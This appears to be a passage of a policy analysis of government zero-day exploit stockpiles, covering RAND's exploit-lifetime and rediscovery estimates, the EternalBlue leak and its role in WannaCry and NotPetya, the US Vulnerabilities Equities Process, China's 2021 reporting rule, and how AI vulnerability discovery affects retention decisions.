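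The 5.7% is a median across 365-day windows. At the end of each window, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the stockpile that had become public, then discarded those exploits before starting the next. In a typical window, only about two thirds of the stockpile was living flaws, and most of the rest was rewritten code or flaws of uncertain status. Counting only living and newly dead flaws raises the figure to roughly 8%.

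The median also doesn't show bad years. If a holder loses 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 28% of its stockpile in five years, the median is 6% and the average is 12%. BUSBY's losses seem to have been similarly uneven, since their standard deviation, 6.8 percentage points, was larger than their median. Exploits that BUSBY found late in a window also count towards that window's stockpile, although outsiders had only a few weeks to find them.

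The length of the window also matters. The median was 0.87% for 90 days, which would add up to a yearly loss of only 3.4%, and zero for 30 days, which would mean that exploits never die. The share for the full 14 years was about 40%. Ablon and Bogart warn that people can support almost any view of rediscovery by choosing a suitable interval. The 13.5% from the survival analysis is the better guide for someone planning to replace lost exploits.

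### Maintaining a stockpile of 20 exploits

At that rate, a holder with 20 exploits loses an average of 2.7 a year. If the exploits fail independently, the holder would by chance lose none in about one year in 18, and five or more in about one in eight. The observed first-year loss of 21% suggests that a holder whose 20 exploits are all new would lose about four in the first year.

Ablon and Bogart's cost estimate covers only the developer's labour. They assume a salary of $150,000 and add 40% for the employer's other costs, which comes to about $805 per working day. BUSBY had not recorded how long it took to find a flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked six outside teams and individuals, and their answers averaged about a month, or 21 working days. Turning the flaw into a working exploit took a median of 22 calendar days, or about 16 working days. The total is 37 working days, or $29,915 per exploit,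 so replacing 2.7 exploits a year costs about $81,000.

| Assumption about the 20 exploits | Lost in a year | Labour to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Constant loss, average life of 6.9 years | 2.7 | $81,000 |
| Observed first-year loss of 21% | 4.2 | $126,000 |
| Constant loss, average life of 1 year | 12.6 | $378,000 |

These are minimum costs, because Ablon and Bogart leave out equipment, failed searches and the work of adapting an exploit to new versions. They also use the median building time, but a budget depends on the average. Most exploits took less than a month, but a tenth took more than 90 days and the slowest took 955. Their chart of building times suggests an average of at least 45 days, which would raise the labour cost to about $43,000 per exploit. Some of that time was idle, because developers put difficult exploits aside and came back to them later.

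Buying replacements costs more. Ablon and Bogart report that most exploits sold to governments cost between $50,000 and $100,000, so buying 2.7 a year would cost $135,000 to $270,000. Errata Security's *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), a practitioner's response, describes the study's prices as about right. Even the higher sum is small for a national intelligence service. Developing 2.7 exploits takes about 100 days of work, so one developer whose searches always succeeded could maintain a stockpile of about 50. The supply of skilled people probably limits a stockpile more than money does.

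Real stockpiles are riskier than this calculation suggests, because exploits do not fail independently. When someone publishes a flaw, other researchers search the same part of the program for more. Ablon and Bogart describe a well-known attack that used flaws in font handling, after which so many people looked for similar flaws that they almost eliminated the whole class. In BUSBY's collection, 24 exploits relied on flaws close to one that had become public. Thirteen were dead by 2016 and nine were still alive.

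Three independent exploits for the same program would all fail within a year only about once in 400 cases, which supports Ablon and Bogart's suggestion that a holder needs only a few backups. If all three flaws are in the same component, the risk could be far higher. Ablon and Bogart propose that holders report surplus flaws to the program's maker, unless those flaws are so close to the one they are keeping that a repair would expose it. Errata Security objected to the word "stockpile" as a biased term that activists use, because it suggests a large reserve, whereas a few backups per program would be a small one.

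### Higher estimates of rediscovery

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public bug reports to estimate how often different parties find the same flaw in *Taking Stock*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. They collected records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. At least two different parties had reported 12.7% of the vulnerabilities overall, with rates of 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Herr and his colleagues concluded that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work.

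These are corrected figures. The first version of the paper appeared in July 2017, and Herr and Schneier acknowledged two mistakes in it later that month in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017). In the October revision, Herr and colleagues explain that they had trusted the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, or from one person reporting the same flaw several times, so they checked the records by hand and recounted. They also removed a thought experiment about intelligence agencies, in which they had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

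The revised count still treats Google as an independent finder, even when ClusterFuzz found the flaw. This is reasonable for estimating how soon a secret flaw will be patched, because a patch ends an exploit no matter who found the flaw. It is less useful for estimating how often a hostile group would find the same flaw, since few attackers can test Chrome on Google's scale.

The similarity between the 12.7% and RAND's yearly loss of 13.5% is a coincidence. Herr and colleagues counted the share of flaws that a second party ever reported, with no fixed period. A second finder also had little time to report a flaw, because the maker already had the first report and would normally issue a patch within months. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened in the first month after the original disclosure. Some of the other flaws would probably have had a second finder later if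 they had stayed unpatched, so in that respect 12.7% is too low for a flaw that someone keeps secret for years.

In another respect it is probably too high, because a sample of reported bugs contains more of the flaws that two people are likely to find at the same time. People who report bugs for rewards often use similar tools on the same popular products, and they tend to report the flaws that are easiest to find. BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws that would support a dependable exploit and were willing to spend weeks on one. Some teams avoid automatic tools because they think manual work leads them to flaws that others miss.

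Rediscovery rates also vary by product. Android's rate was twice Chrome's, though the Android data cover only 2016 and 2017, while the Chrome data go back to 2009. Ablon and Bogart cite other researchers' model, in which the overlap was 9% for software without security testing and 0.08% for more secure software. A single rate for all software would therefore mislead someone holding an exploit, even if everyone agreed on the definition of rediscovery.

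Neither study had access to a government's collection. Herr and colleagues mention one small piece of direct evidence, the leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had previously found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20%, but Herr and colleagues advise scepticism because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

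### Sellers who plan for a year

People who sell exploits often plan for much shorter lifetimes. One team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were happy if a zero-day lasted at least 12 months. The team preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, through changes to the code, so that it could sell new ones. Ablon and Bogart thought the 12-month figure was based more on feeling than on operational data, and about four fifths of the exploits in BUSBY's data lasted longer than a year.

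The exploits BUSBY bought from outsiders fit the shorter figure better. Two of the nine disappeared in code rewrites, and the other seven lasted an average of 521 days, or 1.4 years, before they became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest this may be a reason to develop exploits in-house. An outside seller may offer flaws that are easier to find, or may have shown them to other people. But seven exploits is a very small sample. BUSBY had bought at least five of the nine in 2014 or later, and any purchases from those years that were still in operational use may be among the exploits missing from the records.

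Sellers and RAND also measure different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how long a flaw stayed unknown to the public, but a customer cares whether the exploit works on the target's current version. A routine update can break an exploit without fixing the flaw, so an exploit that nobody maintains may stop working after a year even if its flaw stays secret for seven.

| Estimate | Sample | What it measures | Result |
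|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, survival analysis | 127 exploits | Time until an outsider publishes the flaw | 6.9 years on average, or 13.5% lost a year |
| Ablon and Bogart, yearly windows | 192 exploits, including dormant ones | Share published in a typical year | 5.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 reported flaws | Share that a second party also reports | 12.7%, over no fixed period |
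| One exploit seller | Its own customers | How long a customer expects an exploit to last | At least 12 months |

### What the estimates imply for keeping or disclosing

Commentators mostly took the RAND results as support for keeping vulnerabilities secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argued that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last long enough, an honest government review would rarely vote to share the vulnerabilities the NSA holds. Ablon and Bogart set out two versions of this argument. If programs contain many flaws, reporting one protects users very little, because an attacker can find another. If flaws are scarce and hard to find, a rival is unlikely to find the same one. They also give the opposing view that, when the possible harm is severe enough, any chance that an adversary has the flaw justifies disclosing it.

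Rediscovery is more likely over the time that holders keep exploits than the yearly rates suggest. At 13.5% a year, there is a 52% chance that an outsider will publish a flaw within five years, and even at 5.7% the chance is 25%. Because their estimate was higher, Herr and colleagues urged governments to examine the drawbacks of secrecy more rigorously. RAND's figures support the same request for any flaw that an agency intends to hold for several years.

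A long lifetime can also be an argument for disclosure. If a flaw would become public within a year, the holder gives up little by reporting it, and users gain at most a year of protection. If it would otherwise last seven years, the holder gives up much more, but keeping it secret leaves users exposed for seven years to anyone else who has secretly found it. The decision depends on how likely it is that a hostile group already has the flaw, which neither study measured. Ablon and Bogart thought two secret stockpiles might overlap with each other more than BUSBY's stockpile overlapped with public records, because such groups use similar methods. They thought the overlap might also be smaller, because each group needs only a few flaws per target.

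When flaws tend to be lost affects when an agency should review them. In BUSBY's data, 26 of the 63 deaths came in the first year. A flaw is therefore most likely to be found by someone else when it is new, just after its holder has paid for it and before they have had much chance to use it. An agency that keeps a flaw through its first year can expect a lower but not negligible risk afterwards, of about 11% a year.

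BUSBY's records end in March 2016 and Herr and colleagues' data in 2017. Both predate AI systems that can search for vulnerabilities on a large scale, which have been in use since 2025. If such systems doubled the risk of discovery, the average life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to about 3.5, and a holder of 20 exploits would lose five a year.

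## EternalBlue: a stored exploit that was stolen

EternalBlue was an exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers on a network. Microsoft and several former officials have said it belonged to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group called the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and within eleven weeks other attackers had built it into WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record. The NSA lost EternalBlue to theft, a risk that RAND's study of exploit lifetimes did not measure, and most of the harm was to other people.

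### What former officials report

Most of what is publicly known about the NSA's use of EternalBlue comes from the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a Washington Post report from May 2017. The report relies largely on anonymous former officials, and the NSA did not comment. According to them, the agency used EternalBlue for more than five years, and one former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal". At first the exploit often crashed the computers it attacked, so a senior supervisor had to approve every target. The NSA later made it more stable.

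The approval rule worked much like the threshold in Axelrod and Iliev's model, because it reserved a risky exploit for targets that seemed worth the risk. A more stable exploit is also stealthier, and in the model greater stealth justifies using an exploit more freely.

Some officials reportedly discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. One former employee feared that a target might discover the exploit and use it against the US Defense Department. No record of these discussions is public, so outsiders don't know when they took place or how close the agency came to disclosing the flaw. The praise for the intelligence comes from people who had worked for the agency and is just as hard to check.

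### From the first leak to the patch

The dates of the leaks and the patch are better established. The Shadow Brokers published their first tools, for attacking products from Cisco, Fortinet and other makers, in August 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that the officials leading the investigation doubted two early theories, that an insider like Edward Snowden had leaked the tools and that Russia had hacked into NSA headquarters. In October US authorities announced the arrest of Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor who had allegedly taken almost all of the agency's hacking tools. Former officials told the Post that his copies were identical to the published ones, but it was unclear how the Shadow Brokers had obtained theirs.

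In January 2017 the group listed the tools it held. Microsoft patched the EternalBlue flaw on 14 March. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) pointed out that Microsoft credited nobody with finding the flaw, although it thanked the finders of many others it fixed that month. This fits the former officials' claim that the NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. But emptywheel's *The Shadow Brokers Vulnerability Equities Process* (2017) quotes Microsoft as saying that only reporters had contacted it "in relation to the materials released by Shadow Brokers". Both accounts could be true if the NSA reported the flaws without mentioning the leak.

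The group published a large set of Windows exploits on 14 April, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017), a notice from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of them. Microsoft had already fixed the flaws behind four of these, including EternalBlue, in the March patch. It had fixed the flaws behind four others between 2008 and 2014, and one more before it released Windows Vista. The other three worked only on products it no longer supported.

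When the Shadow Brokers first appeared, only four of the twelve exploits were zero-days that worked against fully updated Windows machines, and a single patch later blocked all four. The other eight worked only against neglected or outdated machines.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's data and demands payment, and its makers had combined EternalBlue with code that copied the program from machine to machine. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, puts the number of affected computers at more than 200,000, in at least 100 countries. SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry* gives more than 300,000. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to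 Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, officials estimated the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions. They attributed the attack to a team backed by North Korea, which is an allegation and not a court finding. A security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more machines on the evening of 12 May by activating a kill switch in the program.

In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them and 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that about 19,500 were cancelled in total. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but at least 139 people with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. The NHS did not calculate the financial cost.

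NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had not kept track of the codes needed to unlock the data, because they aimed to paralyse Ukrainian computer networks. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes it to Russian military intelligence. The malware entered through accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, and reached companies abroad through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

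The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. Crosignani and colleagues list eight public companies whose reported losses total $1.8 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and reinstalled 45,000 PCs. Crosignani and colleagues also used a database of supply relationships to identify the companies' customers, whose profits fell too. They estimate that these customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses, and that those with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

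The customer estimate is uncertain. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported a figure twice as high from the first version of the same study. *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* (Auto Remarketing) repeats another estimate, which puts NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion.

### Why the patch protected some machines

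The March patch removed the flaw, so WannaCry could not use EternalBlue to enter an updated machine, even from an infected computer on the same network. All the infected NHS organisations had computers that were unpatched or too old to receive the patch. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7. Its patch had been available for 59 days, and the NHS's technology body had sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported and patched only after the attack. Some of these were built into equipment such as MRI scanners, which hospitals could not update themselves. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organisations.

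The patch gave less protection against NotPetya. The program could use EternalBlue to enter an unpatched machine, collect administrators' passwords from its memory with a second tool, and use them to get into patched machines, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole company. Some of the damage would probably have happened without EternalBlue, since the password tool was already circulating among hackers. The published loss figures do not separate that damage from the damage that depended on EternalBlue.

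At the patching speeds that Lbath and colleagues cite, 22% to 37% of machines would still be unpatched after 59 days.

### What rediscovery estimates leave out

RAND published its estimates in 2017, too late to influence the NSA's decision, though the agency may have had similar figures from its own records. At RAND's yearly loss rate of 13.5%, an exploit has a 48% chance of staying secret for five years, so it was not unusual for EternalBlue to last that long. If the loss rate was constant, the NSA could have expected it to last another 6.9 years. The risk of rediscovery alone would have given the agency little reason to give it up.

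RAND's records list no exploit as stolen, but this does not show that theft is rare. Even with a 19% chance of theft each year, about one holder in 20 would go 14 years without one. Holders may also fail to notice when an exploit is stolen.

Rediscovery usually ends one exploit, or a few related ones, but a thief can take the whole stockpile at once. Take 20 exploits that each have a 13.5% chance of failing independently within a year, and let *c* be the yearly chance of a theft that ends all of them. An exploit has to escape both dangers to survive the year, so the expected loss is:

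20 × [1 − 0.865 × (1 − *c*)]

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss per year | Chance of losing all 20 in a given year | Chance of a theft within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | Practically zero | None |
| 1% | 2.9 | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 3.0 | 2% | 18% |
| 5% | 3.6 | 5% | 40% |

The theft rates are illustrative, because nobody outside the agencies knows the real ones. At 2% a year, theft barely changes the expected loss, but it gives the holder a nearly one in five chance of losing everything within a decade. Spare exploits for the same target help against rediscovery, but not against a thief who takes the spares too. At RAND's estimate of 37 working days per exploit, one developer would need almost three years to replace all 20.

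### The cost to third parties

In this example, a holder facing a 2% chance of theft loses, on average, about a third of an exploit a year. That is worth roughly $10,000 at RAND's labour prices, although the lost intelligence could be worth far more. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the same theft risk lowers persistence only from 0.865 to 0.848, which hardly affects the best threshold. Their formula has no separate term for harm to bystanders.

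For NotPetya, that harm came to about $9.1 billion, counting the eight companies' losses and the customers' estimated losses. A 2% yearly chance of a similar disaster would cost outsiders about $180 million a year on average. If EternalBlue accounted for only a tenth of the damage, the figure would still be $18 million. Most thefts would probably do much less harm, since few exploits can spread through ordinary office networks without the user doing anything. But a holder who counts only its own losses will spend too little on security and keep dangerous exploits for too long.

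Some of the bystanders were American. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, lost its most important computer systems to NotPetya for about a week.

### Whether the NSA should have disclosed the flaw earlier

The Conversation's *Should spies use secret software vulnerabilities* argues that if the NSA had reported the flaw five years earlier, users would have had much more time to update. The difference would have been greatest for Windows XP, which Microsoft still supported in 2012. The Shadow Brokers could still have published EternalBlue in 2017, but it would have worked on far fewer machines.

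Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, went further in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*. He wanted governments to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling them, and compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates one danger, since thieves can copy an exploit any number of times. Microsoft had an interest in drawing attention to the NSA because the flaw was in its own product, though Smith accepted that his company had the first responsibility.

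Early disclosure would not have protected everyone. According to Wikipedia, millions of systems were still vulnerable at the end of 2018, 21 months after the patch. Hot Air's *In Baltimore and beyond, a stolen NSA tool wreaks havoc* (2019), which reprints New York Times reporting, adds that state hackers from North Korea, Russia and China had used EternalBlue by then.

The case also supports keeping the flaw secret until the theft was known. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, told the Post that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". If the former employees are right, EternalBlue gave the United States more than five years of exceptional intelligence. The agency then warned Microsoft, and users had a patch a month before the exploit became public and two months before WannaCry. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the NSA had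 handled the disclosure properly, but that a senior official should have told the public how urgent the patch was.

However, this defence depends heavily on the Shadow Brokers' timing. If they had published EternalBlue with their first tools in August 2016, there would have been no patch. A former official told the Post that the government decided to alert the affected makers after that first release, but Microsoft's patch came seven months later. In Lbath and colleagues' data, makers typically needed three to four months. Either Microsoft took much longer than that, or the NSA did not report the flaw until late in the year. The agency may not have known which tools the Shadow Brokers had until they published their list in January 2017.

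The case for keeping EternalBlue secret also weakened over time. Snowden took a huge number of secret documents in 2013, which gave the NSA clear evidence that insiders could get past its security. That was a good reason to reconsider an exploit whose own users feared what would happen if it got out. In 2014 the White House set up a new process for reviewing such flaws, but it is not publicly known whether anyone reviewed EternalBlue then. A leak in 2014 could have been worse than the one in 2017, because the US government had not yet begun updating its own vulnerable computers.

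## Keep or disclose: the US review process and China's reporting rule

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to keep a software flaw secret or report it to the software's maker. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the decision. The government first wrote such a procedure in 2010 and revived it in 2014, after the press reported that the NSA had known about a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The NSA denied the report. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry spread using the stolen exploit EternalBlue, the White House published the current rules as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). New America's *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) welcomed the publication. The group had long wanted to reform what it called a highly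 secretive process.

China's 2021 rule requires software makers to tell the state about flaws they learn of, whereas the US review process covers flaws that the government itself finds or buys.

### How the American process works

Under the White House charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An agency must submit for review any flaw that is not publicly known and that the government learned of after 16 February 2010, when the first procedure took effect. A flaw counts as publicly known once its maker knows about it, even if the public does not. Badly configured equipment and the misuse of ordinary features do not count as vulnerabilities.

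The Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its ten members are the Departments of State, the Treasury, Justice, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. A National Security Council official chairs the board, and the NSA, which takes part through the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. Several members mainly want secure networks, but software makers and private users have no seat.

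| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An agency submits the flaw and recommends keeping or disclosing it | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat notifies the other agencies | 1 business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | 5 business days |
| If any agency objects, the agencies' experts discuss the flaw | 7 business days |
| The board decides any case that is still in dispute, by vote if necessary | Monthly meeting, or sooner |
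| After a decision to disclose, the agency informs the maker | 7 business days, where possible |
| The board reconsiders a flaw it has kept | Every year |

An agency that disagrees with the board can take the case to more senior officials.

The charter lists questions for the board to consider. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to make up for the attention the patch would attract. The offensive questions are how useful the flaw is against important targets and whether the government has another way to get the same information. The board also considers how relations with industry and other countries would be affected if people learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter doesn't weight these questions, so two boards could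 follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions.

The board can also choose something between secrecy and disclosure. It can limit how agencies use the flaw, warn allied governments in confidence, or publish advice that protects users without describing the flaw.

The largest gap in the process is that a non-disclosure agreement with a seller, or an agreement with a foreign partner, may prevent an agency from disclosing a flaw. The agency then lists the flaw internally and reports it to the board's chair, while other members learn only how many such flaws each agency has. A classified annex contains the details and an exception for sensitive operations. Sellers who want to sell the same exploit to several customers have a reason to insist on non-disclosure agreements, and an agency that wants to avoid a review has little reason to refuse.

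An agency may also buy the use of an exploit without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The bureau then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The board reconsiders a kept flaw every year until the government discloses it or it becomes public in some other way. The first review comes rather late, since a flaw can go through its first year, which is the riskiest, before the board has to look at it again.

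### What the official counts leave out

The government has published very few figures. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and that affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws it had kept and flaws that makers had fixed before the agency told them. The NSA did not say how many flaws these percentages covered, or how many it had used before disclosing them. The 91% could therefore include flaws it had used for years before reporting them.

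Congress later required a yearly public count. The first, for the 2023 fiscal year, was 39 flaws disclosed to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new to the process and 10 had already gone through it in an earlier year. The government had apparently kept those 10 before, which suggests that reconsideration sometimes changes the outcome.

The count omits how many flaws the government kept that year, how many it held in total, and how many were covered by non-disclosure agreements. It also omits the severity of the 39 flaws and how long the government had held the 10 older ones. If the NSA's 91% still applied, 39 disclosures would imply only about four flaws that the government did not disclose. That would fit a 2016 estimate by Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher at Columbia University, that the government held dozens of zero-days and added fewer than ten a year. But the 91% is an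 old figure from one agency, and neither number covers flaws that agencies never submitted to the board.

### China's 2021 rule

China's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* took effect on 1 September 2021. They require a company that provides hardware or software for networks to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. The report must give the product, the affected versions, the technical nature of the flaw and the harm it could do, but it need not include a working exploit. The company must also fix the flaw and tell its users.

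Independent researchers do not have to report flaws to the ministry, although the rule encourages them to. They generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a fix. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker, so a Chinese researcher can tell an American company about a flaw in its product but cannot share those details with the company's American customers.

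The government showed early on that it expected prompt reports. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a critical flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs. The ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

The European Union also requires fast reporting to officials. Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell there have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. This deadline is shorter than China's, but it applies only to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The Chinese rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found, which are the ones a stockpiler wants.

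The main evidence on where the Chinese reports go is *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They found that the ministry shares its reports with China's national computer emergency centre, which shares vulnerability data with partners including an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft said the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day use by attackers based in China.

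The route from the companies to the intelligence service is therefore fairly well documented, but nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a report filed under the rule. The rise that Microsoft saw could also have come from better detection or from greater effort by Chinese attackers, who were finding zero-days long before 2021.

### One flaw in both systems

An NSA analyst finds the missing check in Heron, the hypothetical messaging app with the flawed picture preview, and submits it on Monday 1 June 2026. The other agencies hear about it by 2 June. The Defense Department wants to keep it because foreign diplomats use Heron. The Commerce Department objects by 9 June because American companies use Heron too. Their experts have until 18 June to agree, but they don't. The board next meets on 14 July.

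If the board votes to keep the flaw, the NSA can use it until the next review in July 2027. At the first-year rate in RAND's data, the chance that someone outside the government will make it public before then is about one in five.

If the board votes to disclose, Heron's maker should hear by 23 July, more than seven weeks after the submission. If the maker also provides the app in China through a subsidiary, the Chinese rule applies, and the maker must describe the flaw to the Chinese ministry by 25 July. A patch usually takes about 100 days, so this one would appear on 31 October. The Chinese authorities would have the description for 98 days before users had a fix. If the description reached a state hacking team that took 22 days to build an exploit, the median RAND found, the team could use the exploit for about eleven weeks before the patch appeared, and for longer against people who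 were slow to update.

An American decision to disclose a flaw can therefore give a rival temporary access to it. This is a reason for the board to weigh the risk and for makers to patch quickly, but a weaker reason for keeping the flaw secret. A patch ends the rival's access within months, whereas a rival that independently finds a secret flaw may be able to use it for years.

The two-day rule binds companies that provide the product, so it does not apply if a Chinese intelligence officer finds the flaw first. China has published no procedure like the VEP for flaws its intelligence services find.

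### Arguments for keeping and for disclosing

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, defended keeping some flaws. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." Supporters of disclosure can reply that the agencies that describe the benefit of keeping a flaw are the ones that want to use it. The other members of the board have to take much of that description on trust, and the people who bear the risk are not on the board.

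Defenders of retention also rely on rediscovery being rare, and RAND's figures suggest that it is uncommon in any one year. American officials have long used the phrase "nobody but us" for flaws that they believe only the United States can find or exploit. AI has made that belief harder to justify. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks. Anand asked how many more had found it without reporting it. A flaw in a shop's checkout is probably much easier to find than one in a hardened phone, so his experience does not show how often others rediscover the flaws that intelligence services keep. But a board that relies on rates from 2017 may now be underestimating the risk of rediscovery.

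Disclosure can also help attackers, because a patch shows them what was wrong. In another test, Anand used a language model to turn a published patch for React, a tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The PHP flaw of October 2026 became dangerous even before its patch was out. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that the developers gave 18 hours' notice so defenders could prepare. Someone then accidentally released a demonstration video, and a security company published its own fix six hours early. Several European governments took websites offline. Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University, calls this close to the best case, since the finders had reported the flaw privately and the maintainers had two months to fix it.

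Keeping a flaw secret usually only postpones this cost, because most flaws become public in the end. Let *b* be the value of using the flaw for another year, *r* the chance that a hostile group finds or steals it during that year, *h* the harm if that happens, and *d* the harm that attackers do with the patch once it is out. With *w* as the discount factor, keeping the flaw for one more year and then disclosing it is better than disclosing it now if:

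*b* + (1 − *w*)*d* > *rh*

Suppose that *w* is 0.9, so only a tenth of the harm from the patch counts in favour of waiting. If *b* is 10, *h* is 500 and *d* is 40, in any common unit, the left side is 14, and keeping the flaw is worthwhile as long as *r* is below 2.8%. At a risk of 2%, the right side is 10, so the board should keep the flaw. If AI doubled both the risk and the harm from patches, the left side would rise to 18 and the right side to 20, so the board should disclose it. These numbers are invented, but they show why faster attacks on new patches do not by themselves justify more secrecy.

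Supporters of retention can also argue that fixing one flaw among many barely protects users, an argument Ablon and Bogart set out. It looks stronger now that AI is finding so many flaws, but that abundance also makes each secret flaw easier to replace, so the agency loses less by disclosing it. The agency has the strongest case for keeping a flaw that is hard to replace and that others are unlikely to find, though it may not be able to tell which flaws those are.

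### More flaws than the board can review

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities means the United States should change how it retains flaws for offensive operations and move beyond the present process. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator when the White House revived that process in 2014. Rapid7, a security company, has also called for the process to be updated.

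Two months earlier, Healey had warned in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) that widespread flaws might again cause most incidents, as they did before attackers came to rely on deceiving people. He recalled that the investment bank where he worked cut itself off from the internet for a week after the SQL Slammer worm of January 2003. There is a good case for disclosing a flaw that can do this kind of damage, however useful it is for intelligence.

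The number of vulnerabilities published each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Most of these never reached the board, which sees only what agencies submit. But agencies can use the same AI tools to find flaws, and the board must reconsider each flaw it keeps every year, so its workload grows with the stockpile. If the government kept 10 new flaws a year and each lasted RAND's average of 6.9 years, it would eventually hold about 69 and have to reconsider about six at every monthly meeting. If it kept 200 a year, it would hold about 1,380 and reconsider 115 at each meeting. Even if AI halved the average lifetime, each agenda would still include about 58 old flaws in addition to the new cases, too many for ten agencies to debate seriously in one meeting.

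A rule could reduce the board's load by requiring automatic disclosure of any flaw that a widely available AI model can find, since a rival could run the same model. The board could then spend its time on flaws that took unusual skill or access to find. But the agency itself would probably test whether the model can find a flaw, and it could do so half-heartedly when it wanted to keep one.

Journalist Chang Che thinks the larger change is that fixing flaws now matters more than finding them. In *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, he reports that one week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its exposed services and China only 4%. A single flaw is weak evidence about a country's overall defences. The ministry's two-day deadline speeds up reports from software makers, but schools and local water companies can still leave updates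 uninstalled.

### Gold Eagle and its critics

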